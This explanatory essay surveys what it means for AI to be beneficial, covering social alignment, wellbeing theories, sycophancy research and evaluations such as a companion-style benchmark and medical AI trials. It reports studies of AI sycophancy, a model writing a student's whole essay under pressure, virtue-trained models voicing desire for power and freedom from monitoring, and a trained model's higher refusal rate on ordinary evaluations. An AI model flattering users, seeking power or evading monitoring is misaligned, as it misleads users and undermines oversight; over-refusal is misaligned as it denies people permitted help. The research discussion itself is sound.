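Gabriel prefers alignment with values because moral principles can combine the other senses. Mill's harm principle, for example, would let the café owner direct his assistant as he liked unless doing so harmed someone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's notion of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that matter only as a means to something else. Researchers can at least ask people about these criteria, though the café owner might say he cares about honesty and still deceive his rival.

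### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, complain that definitions of alignment, including Russell's, often don't make clear who "we" are. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects. By these definitions, the café assistant is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

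Korinek and Balwit give the example of Ted, who builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The program uses names, addresses and colleges instead, and reproduces the bias of past hiring decisions. They call this a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes politics more polarised. Mark finds out and keeps running it, which makes this a failure of social alignment.

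In another version of the story, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and Korinek and Balwit count the same recommender as a failure of direct alignment. The software and the harm are the same, and only Mark's attitude differs. Likewise, if Ted had not cared about bias, his program would have been directly aligned and just as unfair to applicants. Both systems harm the people they affect, whatever Ted and Mark want. Knowing whether a system is directly aligned therefore reveals little about whether it is beneficial, unless one also knows what its operator wants.

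The two failures call for different remedies. Better engineering would help Ted, who already has the right goal, but not the version of Mark who carries on, since a better recommender might polarise people even more. For Mark's case, Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws and taxes.

The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction that its price doesn't reflect. The polarisation caused by Mark's recommender, for example, harms people who may never have used it. Externalities can also be good. A tool that helps scientists make discoveries may be worth far more to society than its developer earns from it.

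A socially aligned system may still leave others worse off, if society would accept the balance of gains and losses. The café owner's rival would lose just as much money to better coffee as to fake reviews, but societies generally allow competition on quality and condemn the fake reviews. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about two companies whose AI systems compete. Each imposes large losses on the other, but both can be socially aligned if they keep to the rules and consumers gain.

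Social alignment also doesn't require machines to always help whoever needs it most. In the Science Focus article, Russell imagines Harriet, who comes home hungry to find that her altruistic robot, Robbie, is leaving to help people in Somalia who need it more. Few people would buy such a robot. A society that lets people spend their time and money as they choose would presumably also let their robots make them dinner.

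### Adding up what a society wants

Economists often represent the goals of a society with a social welfare function, which gives each possible outcome a single score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, takes the utility of the worst-off person:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ (utilitarian)

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) (Rawlsian)

Suppose Mark could offer three versions of his feed, each affecting equal numbers of users and bystanders. Mark is only one person, so his own utility barely changes the total.

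| Feed | Each user | Each bystander | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The utilitarian function ranks the mixed feed higher, while the Rawlsian one ranks the plain feed higher. An engineer would have to choose between the two functions before training a system to maximise "social welfare", and the data would not settle that choice. People's utilities would also be hard to measure. As Benavoli and colleagues note, people's choices reveal the order of their preferences but not their exact strength. Both functions need more than that order, because they compare one person's utility with another's.

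Voting does not avoid the problem. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet noticed this in the eighteenth century. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no way of turning individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions, unless one person dictates the result.

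Korinek and Balwit think social alignment is possible even though a complete ranking of what society wants is generally out of reach, because a partial ranking is enough to be useful. In the example, all the users and bystanders agree that the outrage feed is worse than either alternative, but they disagree about which alternative is better. A socially aligned system follows the rankings on which people agree, so Mark should drop the outrage feed, but those rankings don't yet determine what should replace it.

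This seems right, but requiring unanimity would be too strict. Mark earns the most from the outrage feed, and if his preference could block the ranking, no system would be misaligned as long as its owner was happy with it. Korinek and Balwit allow for near-universal agreement, which solves the problem when the dissenters are one owner and a few investors. It is much less clear what to do when they are a large minority with a lot to lose, such as the workers in an industry that AI is about to automate. Korinek and Balwit suggest rights as one way to express a partial ranking, because they protect some things for everyone and leave other choices open.

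The ranking covers less as the group gets larger, because a university can agree on more than a country can, and a country on more than humanity can. Korinek and Balwit's examples of near-universal agreement are that AI should not cause human extinction and that people should not lose all their work to machines without some other means of support. There was disagreement even among people who attended the Future of Life Institute's next conference on beneficial AI. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) describes how the institute surveyed the participants and held panels on the questions that divided them most, including who or what should be in control and what goal civilisation should strive for.

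Such disagreement raises the question of who should decide. Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise treats the choice of values as political, since otherwise some people would impose their views on the rest. Korinek and Balwit raise the same worry about well-meaning developers, arguing that someone who sincerely tries to do what society wants but misjudges what that is acts in effect as a dictator.

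A fair procedure would not ensure a beneficial result, because people can vote for things that make them worse off. But it would at least give the people a decision would harm a say in it, which neither the café's rival nor H's neighbour had.

### Who else counts

Russell's principles mention only human preferences. Under them, a system that made eggs cheaper by crowding hens more tightly would count as beneficial unless enough people minded. Korinek and Balwit want to include everyone a system affects, but they look for agreement only among people. A practice that nearly all humans accepted could therefore be socially aligned however badly it treated animals. O'Keefe's wording is broader because it covers moral patients, which include hens if their welfare matters.

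Gabriel asks whether the interests of animals, other sentient beings and people not yet born should count, and thinks an appeal to interests alone cannot answer this. He notes that a system aligned with the preferences of people alive today would protect future generations only as much as people today care about them, which is probably not very much for generations in the distant future. He prefers to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right. The same argument applies to animals if they also matter in their own right.

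It is less clear whether AI systems could be among the beneficiaries. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that people could owe duties to a machine because it is an agent, such as a duty not to lie to it just for convenience. But the paper expresses doubt that machines, as we normally think of them, are similar enough to sentient creatures for anyone to have a duty to promote their welfare. If that is right, lying to a robot could be wrong without making the robot worse off. If some future system were sentient, its welfare would have to count too. The participants in 2019 were divided on whether they would want such a system to exist.

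## Beneficial as helping people live well

An AI assistant could do exactly what its user wants, harm nobody else, and still be bad for her. She might want flattery, or quick answers that teach her nothing. Some researchers therefore want to build AI that helps people live well, and treat what people ask for as only a rough guide to what is good for them.

*Positive Alignment*, published in May 2026 by Ruben Laukkonen of the University of Oxford and fifteen colleagues, sets out the fullest version of this idea. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, writing for themselves and not for their employers. They define positive alignment as building AI that is safe and cooperative and that also promotes "human and ecological flourishing" in a way that is pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive and user-authored.

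Flourishing here includes health, satisfaction with life, purpose, character and close relationships. "Pluralistic" means that the systems don't assume one picture of the good life. "Polycentric" means that many institutions share decisions about what the systems should aim for. "Context-sensitive" means that the systems adapt to circumstances, since what helps a child may not help an adult. "User-authored" means that people set the goals for their own lives. "Ecological" extends the aim to animals and the natural world, which Russell's three principles left out.

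*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* uses "positive alignment" in a different sense, where it concerns the properties we want a system to have and "negative alignment" concerns the properties we don't want. If training makes a model better at mathematics but also makes it invent more facts, its positive alignment has improved and its negative alignment has worsened, whether or not anyone's life has gone better.

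### Aiming at something good

Laukkonen and colleagues compare alignment with the history of psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on diagnosing and treating illness. They made a lot of progress, but no one can learn what a good life is from a test for depression. Psychologists later began to study wellbeing, purpose and character directly, in a field called positive psychology. Laukkonen and colleagues think alignment has reached the same point, and call the existing work on preventing harm "negative alignment."

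They also cite research in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, and suggest that aiming at good behaviour might prevent bad behaviour in AI too. That may be true, but studies of patients are very weak evidence about language models.

They illustrate the idea with attractors, a concept from dynamical systems theory. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Flattery, manipulation and made-up facts are bad attractors. Safety training steers the model away from them, but the model can still end up anywhere in a wide range of behaviour that is merely not unsafe. Positive alignment would add good attractors, each a stable way of behaving well in some setting. A model that settled into one of these would avoid the bad states without needing a separate rule against each.

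This is only a picture, since Laukkonen and colleagues don't give equations for it or map it for a real model. But it implies that a model trained towards good conduct should also avoid harms nobody specifically trained it to avoid, which can be tested.

### Four charges against safety alone

Laukkonen and colleagues make four complaints about alignment that aims only at safety. One, which they call "floor without ceiling", is that safety rules prohibit bad answers but don't describe excellent ones. Current models refuse more than 97% of harmful requests, up from almost none in early models, but this figure doesn't measure how good their other answers are. The complaint is correct, but it is an argument about definitions. Laukkonen and colleagues also claim that a model could satisfy every safety rule and still do subtle harm over years of use, which is an empirical claim for which they give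 no data.

Their complaint about preferences has the most evidence. Developers commonly train assistants by having people compare two answers, then making answers like the preferred one more likely. If people prefer flattery to truth, the assistant will learn to flatter, which is known as sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies of sycophancy in personal advice. In one, 500 people discussed a problem of their own with three unlabelled versions of an assistant, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version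 to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of these versions or to no AI. Those with an assistant were to have twelve conversations over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups spent as much time with other people and did not differ in emotional wellbeing. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked topics on which uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship. Also, the people who chose the sycophantic version were not the same people who reported lower satisfaction.

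*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against her own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate collection of user feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the ratings may reflect a conflict between short-term preferences and long-term interests, but accept that they could also reflect a robust desire to defer.

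People may also follow advice that does not help them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a British trial in which 75% of participants who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve.

Some users see benefits in AI flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes one ChatGPT user's comment that AI validation had brought "real positive outcomes" for someone's mental health. A few such comments can't show how common this is, but they are a reason not to treat all validation as harmful.

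Critics complain that safety training builds in hidden moral positions. An assistant will refuse to help build a bomb but may help optimise a factory farm, which someone who cares about farm animals would not consider neutral. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a smaller example. Researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a model's word associations broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which links were stereotypes.

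Some evidence supports this complaint too. Laukkonen and colleagues cite findings that language models over-represent the views of Western, liberal and educated people, and that standard alignment training can make a model's answers less like the spread of human opinion. But the complaint also applies to positive alignment. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that any call for alignment includes a cultural viewpoint, and that many people will find the result less than ideal or even harmful.

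The remaining complaint is that lists of prohibitions don't scale. As AI systems act in more settings, developers can't foresee and ban every harm, but a positive aim might carry over to situations nobody foresaw. Laukkonen and colleagues argue for this without testing it, but Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI have since tested part of it. They rewarded one model for beneficial traits and trained a control on the same conversations, rewarding it for generic helpfulness. The first model improved on seven of ten representative evaluations, while the control did not improve significantly on any. The gains therefore came from rewarding beneficial traits, not from the conversations.

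The trained model was also harder to corrupt. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to act as bad medical advisers, the trained model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

These results fit the attractor picture, but they don't show that prohibitions generalise badly, because Jagadeesh and colleagues did not train a model on a long list of prohibitions for comparison. Several of their traits, such as openness to correction, are also ordinary safety goals. The trained model also refused more often than the comparison model, in 23.9% of responses on alignment evaluations against 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats against 1.5%. That is a little awkward for an approach meant to go beyond refusal, but the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only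 the cases in which neither model refused.

### Four theories and one business plan

Anyone who wants AI to help people live well needs some idea of what living well is. Laukkonen and colleagues sort the philosophical answers into four families.

Suppose Lena wants to use her $60,000 in savings to open a board-game shop. Rent and other fixed costs would be $8,000 a month, and she would make $10 on each sale, so she would need 800 sales a month to break even. A similar shop in the next town makes about 300. At that rate, she would lose $5,000 a month and run out of savings in a year. She sends the plan to an AI assistant and asks it to tell her how brilliant the plan is.

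According to hedonic theories, a life goes well if it contains pleasure and satisfaction and little suffering. Praise would give Lena a pleasant evening, but losing her savings would make her miserable for much longer. If she is likely to act on the plan, an assistant guided by a hedonic theory would warn her as gently as it could.

Conative theories identify wellbeing with getting what one wants. On the crudest version, the assistant should praise Lena because she wants praise. But most defenders give weight to what she would want if she were informed, or to the desires she wishes she had. Lena presumably wants her shop to survive more than she wants a compliment, so the assistant should point out the missing 500 sales. If she already knew about them and only wanted encouragement before a difficult meeting with her bank, the assistant could encourage her.

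Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include understanding, achievement, relationships and autonomy. Lena would then be worse off for having a false belief about her plan, even if the belief had no bad consequences, so the assistant should tell her the truth. Because autonomy is also on the list, the assistant should leave the decision to her.

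Perfectionist theories hold that living well means developing human capacities and virtues, such as courage and practical wisdom. An assistant built on one might ask Lena where her sales figure came from and let her find the mistake, instead of just giving her the answer. She might well find this irritating, but the aim would be to help her judge her next plan better on her own.

All four theories can support an honest answer if Lena is about to sign a lease. But if she will never open the shop and just enjoys planning it, a hedonist has little reason to spoil that enjoyment, while an objective list theorist still has some reason to correct her.

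Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between the theories because they think the elements support one another. Virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. That seems plausible for the lease, where one answer serves all of these. It doesn't help with the daydream, where the assistant has to put either Lena's pleasure or her understanding first. They do accept that when values fundamentally conflict, designing AI involves a moral choice and can't be reduced to optimisation.

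One's theory of wellbeing also affects how bad the results on sycophancy look. If only mood counts, the sycophantic assistant did its users no harm in three weeks. Someone who counts relationships would worry more about the drop in social satisfaction, although that measures how people felt about their interactions, not how good the interactions were. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the sycophantic version's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, which might matter most to a perfectionist.

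### What developers would do differently

Laukkonen and colleagues propose changes at every stage of building a model. The right-hand column applies them to Lena.

| Stage | Proposed change | What it could mean for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Test how the model weighs moral considerations, and whether users grow in skill and independence | Testers check whether she can assess her next plan alone |
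| Data | Add thoughtful, considerate discussion and ethical ideas from many cultures, with synthetic examples where few exist | The model has seen many people criticise a friend's plan kindly |
| Pretraining | Give such material more weight from the start, and test for moral and cultural competence early | Candour is part of the model before anyone fine-tunes it |
| Post-training | Reward traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately, and train on long interactions | A pleasant tone can't make up for a false answer |
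| Memory | Track users' goals, and put considered ones ahead of impulses | The assistant remembers that she promised herself not to risk her savings |
| Deployment | Let users and communities adapt the model, and keep monitoring and updating it | She can choose a blunt business adviser |

They want to start as early as pretraining because it shapes much of a model's later behaviour, and alignment added afterwards can be fragile. Few of these proposals have been tested directly, and some could backfire. For example, memory lets an assistant personalise its responses, and Ibrahim and colleagues point to evidence that personalisation may increase sycophancy. An assistant that knew Lena well could hold her to her goals, but it could also tell her what she likes to hear.

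Training virtues into a model may also have drawbacks. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned models on different constitutions, which are written principles for criticising and revising a model's answers. One described a virtuous agent that pursues excellence and values honesty, justice, and its own autonomy and dignity. Another described a subordinate agent that takes its goals from humans. The virtuous models did especially well on ordinary safety tests, such as whether they would help someone make a weapon. But the more of this training they received, the more they showed attitudes that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, including a desire for more power and for freedom from constant monitoring. The subordinate models showed these attitudes least but were the easiest to misuse.

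The virtuous constitution was designed for the AI's own flourishing, which is not what Lena needs from an adviser. Laukkonen and colleagues could ask for honesty and compassion without also asking for a sense of dignity. Del Pinal and colleagues trained all the traits together, so their results don't show which ones caused the problems.

### A wellbeing mode

In August 2026, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues made a smaller proposal in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. They are concerned with emotional support and life advice, and would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising.

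They describe six ways in which preference training fails people who want advice about their lives. Raters judge one answer at a time, so training favours whatever pleases the user in the next turn, and companies' user-retention targets reinforce this. The model then learns to confuse sympathy with agreement. The results that matter may arrive weeks later, when it is hard to tell which answer contributed to them. Tests of single sessions miss harms that build up slowly. Ratings come from the user, so effects on other people hardly count. The assistant also acts as a compliant concierge, even when the user needs somebody to challenge her.

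Anderson and colleagues illustrate several of these with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth. Testing any single answer would not reveal the problem. Their evidence is uneven. They cite experiments on sycophancy, but for the slow harms they rely partly on news reports about users who lost touch with reality.

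A developer who accepted all this would still face three tensions, which Anderson and colleagues call When, Who and How. In Lena's case, "When" is the choice between her mood tonight and her finances next year. "Who" is whether the assistant should consider only Lena or also others, such as a husband who shares the savings. "How" is whether it should do as she asks or push back. Anderson and colleagues would let her choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that polishes the plan, a collaborator that works through it with her or a coach that challenges it. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly in terms of her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it.

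They suggest three kinds of training signal for such a mode. The cheapest is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. The most expensive is to find out how people fared and compare whole conversations. In between, developers could train a model to predict the eventual outcome from a partial conversation. Let Φ be the predicted chance that Lena will be glad of the advice in a year. Each answer then earns an extra reward:

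extra reward = Φ(after the answer) − Φ(before the answer)

If Φ starts at 0.4 and praise would lower it to 0.3, the reward for praise is −0.1. If a question about the sales figure would raise it to 0.6, the reward for the question is +0.2. The assistant gets useful feedback at once instead of waiting a year. If Φ is set to zero when the conversation ends, the extra rewards add up to minus Φ's starting value whatever the assistant says, so they don't change which strategy is best. Anderson and colleagues stress that this technique, called potential-based shaping, can't determine what the best outcome is. Predicting whether someone will be "glad of the advice" already favours a desire theory, and a perfectionist would want to predict something else.

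They also consider the easier alternative of adding a coach button without changing the training, but argue that a model trained to please would keep counteracting the button.

A harder problem is whether people would choose the mode. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a range of styles is unlikely to be enough alone, because most people in their choice study chose the flattering version even after trying the others. But the versions were unlabelled, and participants had only three turns with each before choosing. Someone who sees the word "coach" and knows what it means might choose differently, just as people who enjoy unhealthy food still hire personal trainers. Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to test whether clear information would change the choice.

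### Objections and replies

Neither proposal seems to have drawn a published reply so far, but both papers discuss objections, and work on related questions suggests some more.

The most obvious worry is paternalism. An assistant that aims at Lena's good might override her wishes or quietly steer her towards its developers' idea of a good life. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's can disempower her, even if it aims to help. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that users should set the goals. If Lena has asked the assistant to stop her from gambling with her savings, it respects her wishes by objecting to the shop. They contrast guidance she has consented to with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces her goals.

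This is a good reply as long as Lena's goals don't change. Suppose she tells the assistant she has changed her mind and wants only support. If it agrees at once, her earlier instruction achieved very little, but if it keeps resisting, it is overriding a competent adult. Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant do as she now asks, which seems right, at least after one clear warning. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an assistant may resist a user's stated preferences.

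User authorship also covers only part of Anderson and colleagues' programme. Lena can set goals for the assistant's memory and choose its manner, but developers decide which texts to favour in pretraining long before she uses it. They admit that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults, labels and interface, and they want auditors to examine those choices too.

**Disagreement about the good life.** Even if every user is free to choose, somebody has to decide what the options are, and societies disagree deeply about what a good life is. Laukkonen and colleagues propose spreading these decisions across many groups. Developers would supply adaptable base models, and communities, professional bodies and companies would add their own values. An online forum could set the norms for AI agents in its space, and a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity.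 Groups that disliked a version could leave with a copy and change it. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish this from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if it were wiser, because they don't assume that such reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusions.

In a small precedent for public involvement, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias and performed equally well on benchmarks.

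Having many centres reduces the danger that one company or government imposes its values on everyone, but not every user gets to choose the values of the AI they use. The child who learns from the homeschooling package didn't choose it. Großmann objects more generally that a fair process only moves the problem, because people must then agree on what is fair. He adds that AI may change the values by which people later judge it. If Lena came to expect agreement from her friends after years of flattery, she might sincerely choose a flattering assistant, and that assistant would count as user-authored.

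*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects the emphasis on preferences altogether. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, because evolution shaped our values for short-term survival and tribal cohesion. Aspirations might be a better target, but someone would have to decide which of our wishes are aspirations and which are flaws, and that raises the worry about paternalism again. Laukkonen and colleagues can't entirely avoid this worry either, since they want base models to protect liberty and pluralism but acknowledge that some cultures reject those values.

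Safety researchers already study sycophancy and dependence, so it is unclear how much positive alignment adds. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this work but compare it to whack-a-mole, because researchers tackle each problem separately and sometimes only after it has hurt people. But a safety team could also adopt their method of rewarding good traits, and would have reason to if it prevents flattery better than a rule against flattery does.

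Under the broad definition of safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, an assistant that flattered Lena into losing her savings would be a safety failure, but one that told her about the missing 500 sales and never helped her learn to read a budget would not. Under positive alignment, the assistant should also help her learn, but there is much less evidence about this kind of benefit. The studies of flattery and disempowerment examine how assistants can leave people worse off. They don't show that an assistant can make people wiser or improve their lives more than a merely harmless one would.

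## How to tell whether an AI system does good

To find out whether an AI system makes people's lives better, researchers have to compare how people fare with it to how they would have fared without it. A capability score doesn't measure this difference, because it doesn't depend on what people would have used instead. Suppose a maths tutoring program answers 98% of exam questions correctly. A class that uses it for a year raises its average mark from 60 to 70, while a similar class without it goes from 60 to 68, so the program's benefit is 2 marks. But if the school would otherwise have hired human tutors, who would have brought the class to 73, the program has left the students 3 marks worse off.

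A more capable program could do less good. Students have little reason to attempt their homework if a program solves it flawlessly, and they might learn more from one that often gets stuck.

Nobody can observe the same student both with the program and without it, so researchers decide at random who uses it. With enough students, the two groups differ only slightly in other ways, so the marks of the group without the program are a good estimate of what the other group would have scored without it:

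average benefit ≈ average mark with the program − average mark without it

Trials like this are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence about AI is of other kinds.

| Evidence | How it might work for the tutor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Researchers check whether it gives hints or just answers | How students respond |
| Simulated use | Another model plays a student who keeps asking for the answer | Whether anyone learns |
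| Randomised trial | Half the classes get the tutor, and everyone sits the same exam without it | Whether the gains last, or occur in other schools |
| Effect at scale | Researchers compare districts that adopted it earlier and later | Which of many changes caused the difference |

Evidence lower in the table is closer to what people care about but takes longer to collect. A developer can test a model's behaviour before releasing it. By the time researchers publish a trial, the developer has often replaced the model they tested.

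### Simulated teenagers and adults

OpenAI's evaluations of beneficial traits mostly test model behaviour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the user. The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 809 metrics, each describing something an assistant might do. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging a user's friendships, and 349 describe undesirable behaviour, such as making a value judgement on the user's behalf. A model passes a metric if it shows the desirable behaviour or avoids the undesirable one.

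A language model drafted the metrics from 26 benchmarks, some of which outside experts submitted for the project. Experts on the team then revised the drafts.

For each metric, a model wrote three situations, each in one version for a teenager and one for an adult. Another model then played the user for up to six turns, with instructions to try to make the assistant fail. In one example, a learner asks the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course for them, then mentions at the third turn that the enrolment deadline is approaching. A third model read the transcript and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten assistants this way produced 48,540 conversations.

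The assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They differed much more in how often they avoided the undesirable behaviour, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The worst results were for learning, where the assistants did what a good teacher would do 45.9% of the time and avoided what a bad one would do only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in."

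Results for physical health were also mixed. The assistants usually gave useful information (72.9%), but they avoided the undesirable behaviours in only 34.9% of conversations, mostly because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without a clinician involved. Whether that is bad for the user depends on what care she could otherwise get. A suggested diagnosis is risky if she could see a doctor tomorrow but stays at home because of it, but it may be the best help available if her next appointment is in three months.

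On average, the assistants avoided undesirable behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults, but on some metrics they treated teenagers worse. They were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps for a teenager to try alone, and 20 points less likely to give emotional support without encouraging dependence. Each of these figures is based on only 30 conversations per age group, so the larger gap is a difference of eight conversations.

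Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to check a sample. The automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, which is respectable given that pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time on the four metrics that several of them rated. The experts were less satisfied with the tests themselves, and considered the example conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments.

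Even with a perfect judge, the benchmark could not have shown whether the assistants did anyone any good. Its users were simulated, so it could not measure how a student later did on an exam or whether a lonely teenager became lonelier. The conversations ended after six turns, which is too short to reveal a dependence that takes months to develop. The benchmark also had no baseline, such as a matching student who wrote the essay without help. And because the simulated users were trying to make the assistants fail, the failure rates don't show how often the same failures happen in ordinary use.

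Simulation is still a good way to find faults before release. For example, a model that writes the whole essay for a simulated student who keeps asking will probably do the same for a real student.

### Two studies of diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients. Earlier comparisons between AI and doctors mostly used multiple-choice questions that supplied all the relevant facts, whereas MAI-DxO has to ask for them. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask about the patient's history, order tests and revise their hypotheses as results come in.

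*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These differences show that the system is much better than a generalist working alone at choosing questions and tests in a written case. But a hospital patient with a baffling illness would normally see specialists, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the comparison did not include specialist teams. If a specialist team had solved 75% of the cases, the system's advantage would be 8 points instead of 47. Real patients also forget symptoms and miss appointments, and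 a correct diagnosis improves their health only if it leads to better treatment.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Using real patients will remove the doubt about simulated ones, but the study won't settle whether the system makes anyone healthier.

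The evidence on breast cancer screening is more advanced. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and helped them spot tumours.

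AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises a trial in which sensitivity, the share of cancers caught at screening, was 80.5% for radiologists with AI and 73.8% for those without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result, so the rate of false alarms was the same. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

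The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. These matter because they include tumours that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a fall of 12%. Based on the group sizes in the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other had interval cancers. A difference of 11 women among more than 100,000 could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%.

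The result was enough for the trial's purpose, which was to check that AI didn't make screening much worse. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rise in interval cancers of up to 20%, and the result falls just inside that limit. The trial did not prove either that AI reduces interval cancers or that it makes no difference to them.

The gain in sensitivity does not show how many women benefited. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase in the earlier results. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of tumours, so most of the additional cancers would probably have stayed hidden for the whole two years without AI. Some of the women with these cancers presumably benefited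 from earlier treatment. Others may have had tumours that grew too slowly ever to cause trouble, in which case treatment only harmed them. Researchers would have to follow both groups for much longer to find out how many women were in each position, and whether fewer died with AI screening.

Based on this result, a Swedish health service could adopt the system and expect to cut its radiologists' readings by nearly half while finding more cancers without more false alarms. A country where only one radiologist reads each scan could conclude less from the result, because its baseline is different.

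### Students and lonely people

Few trials outside medicine are this large, but some have measured how people fared, and one of the clearest is about tutoring. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised maths with their usual books and notes, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers.

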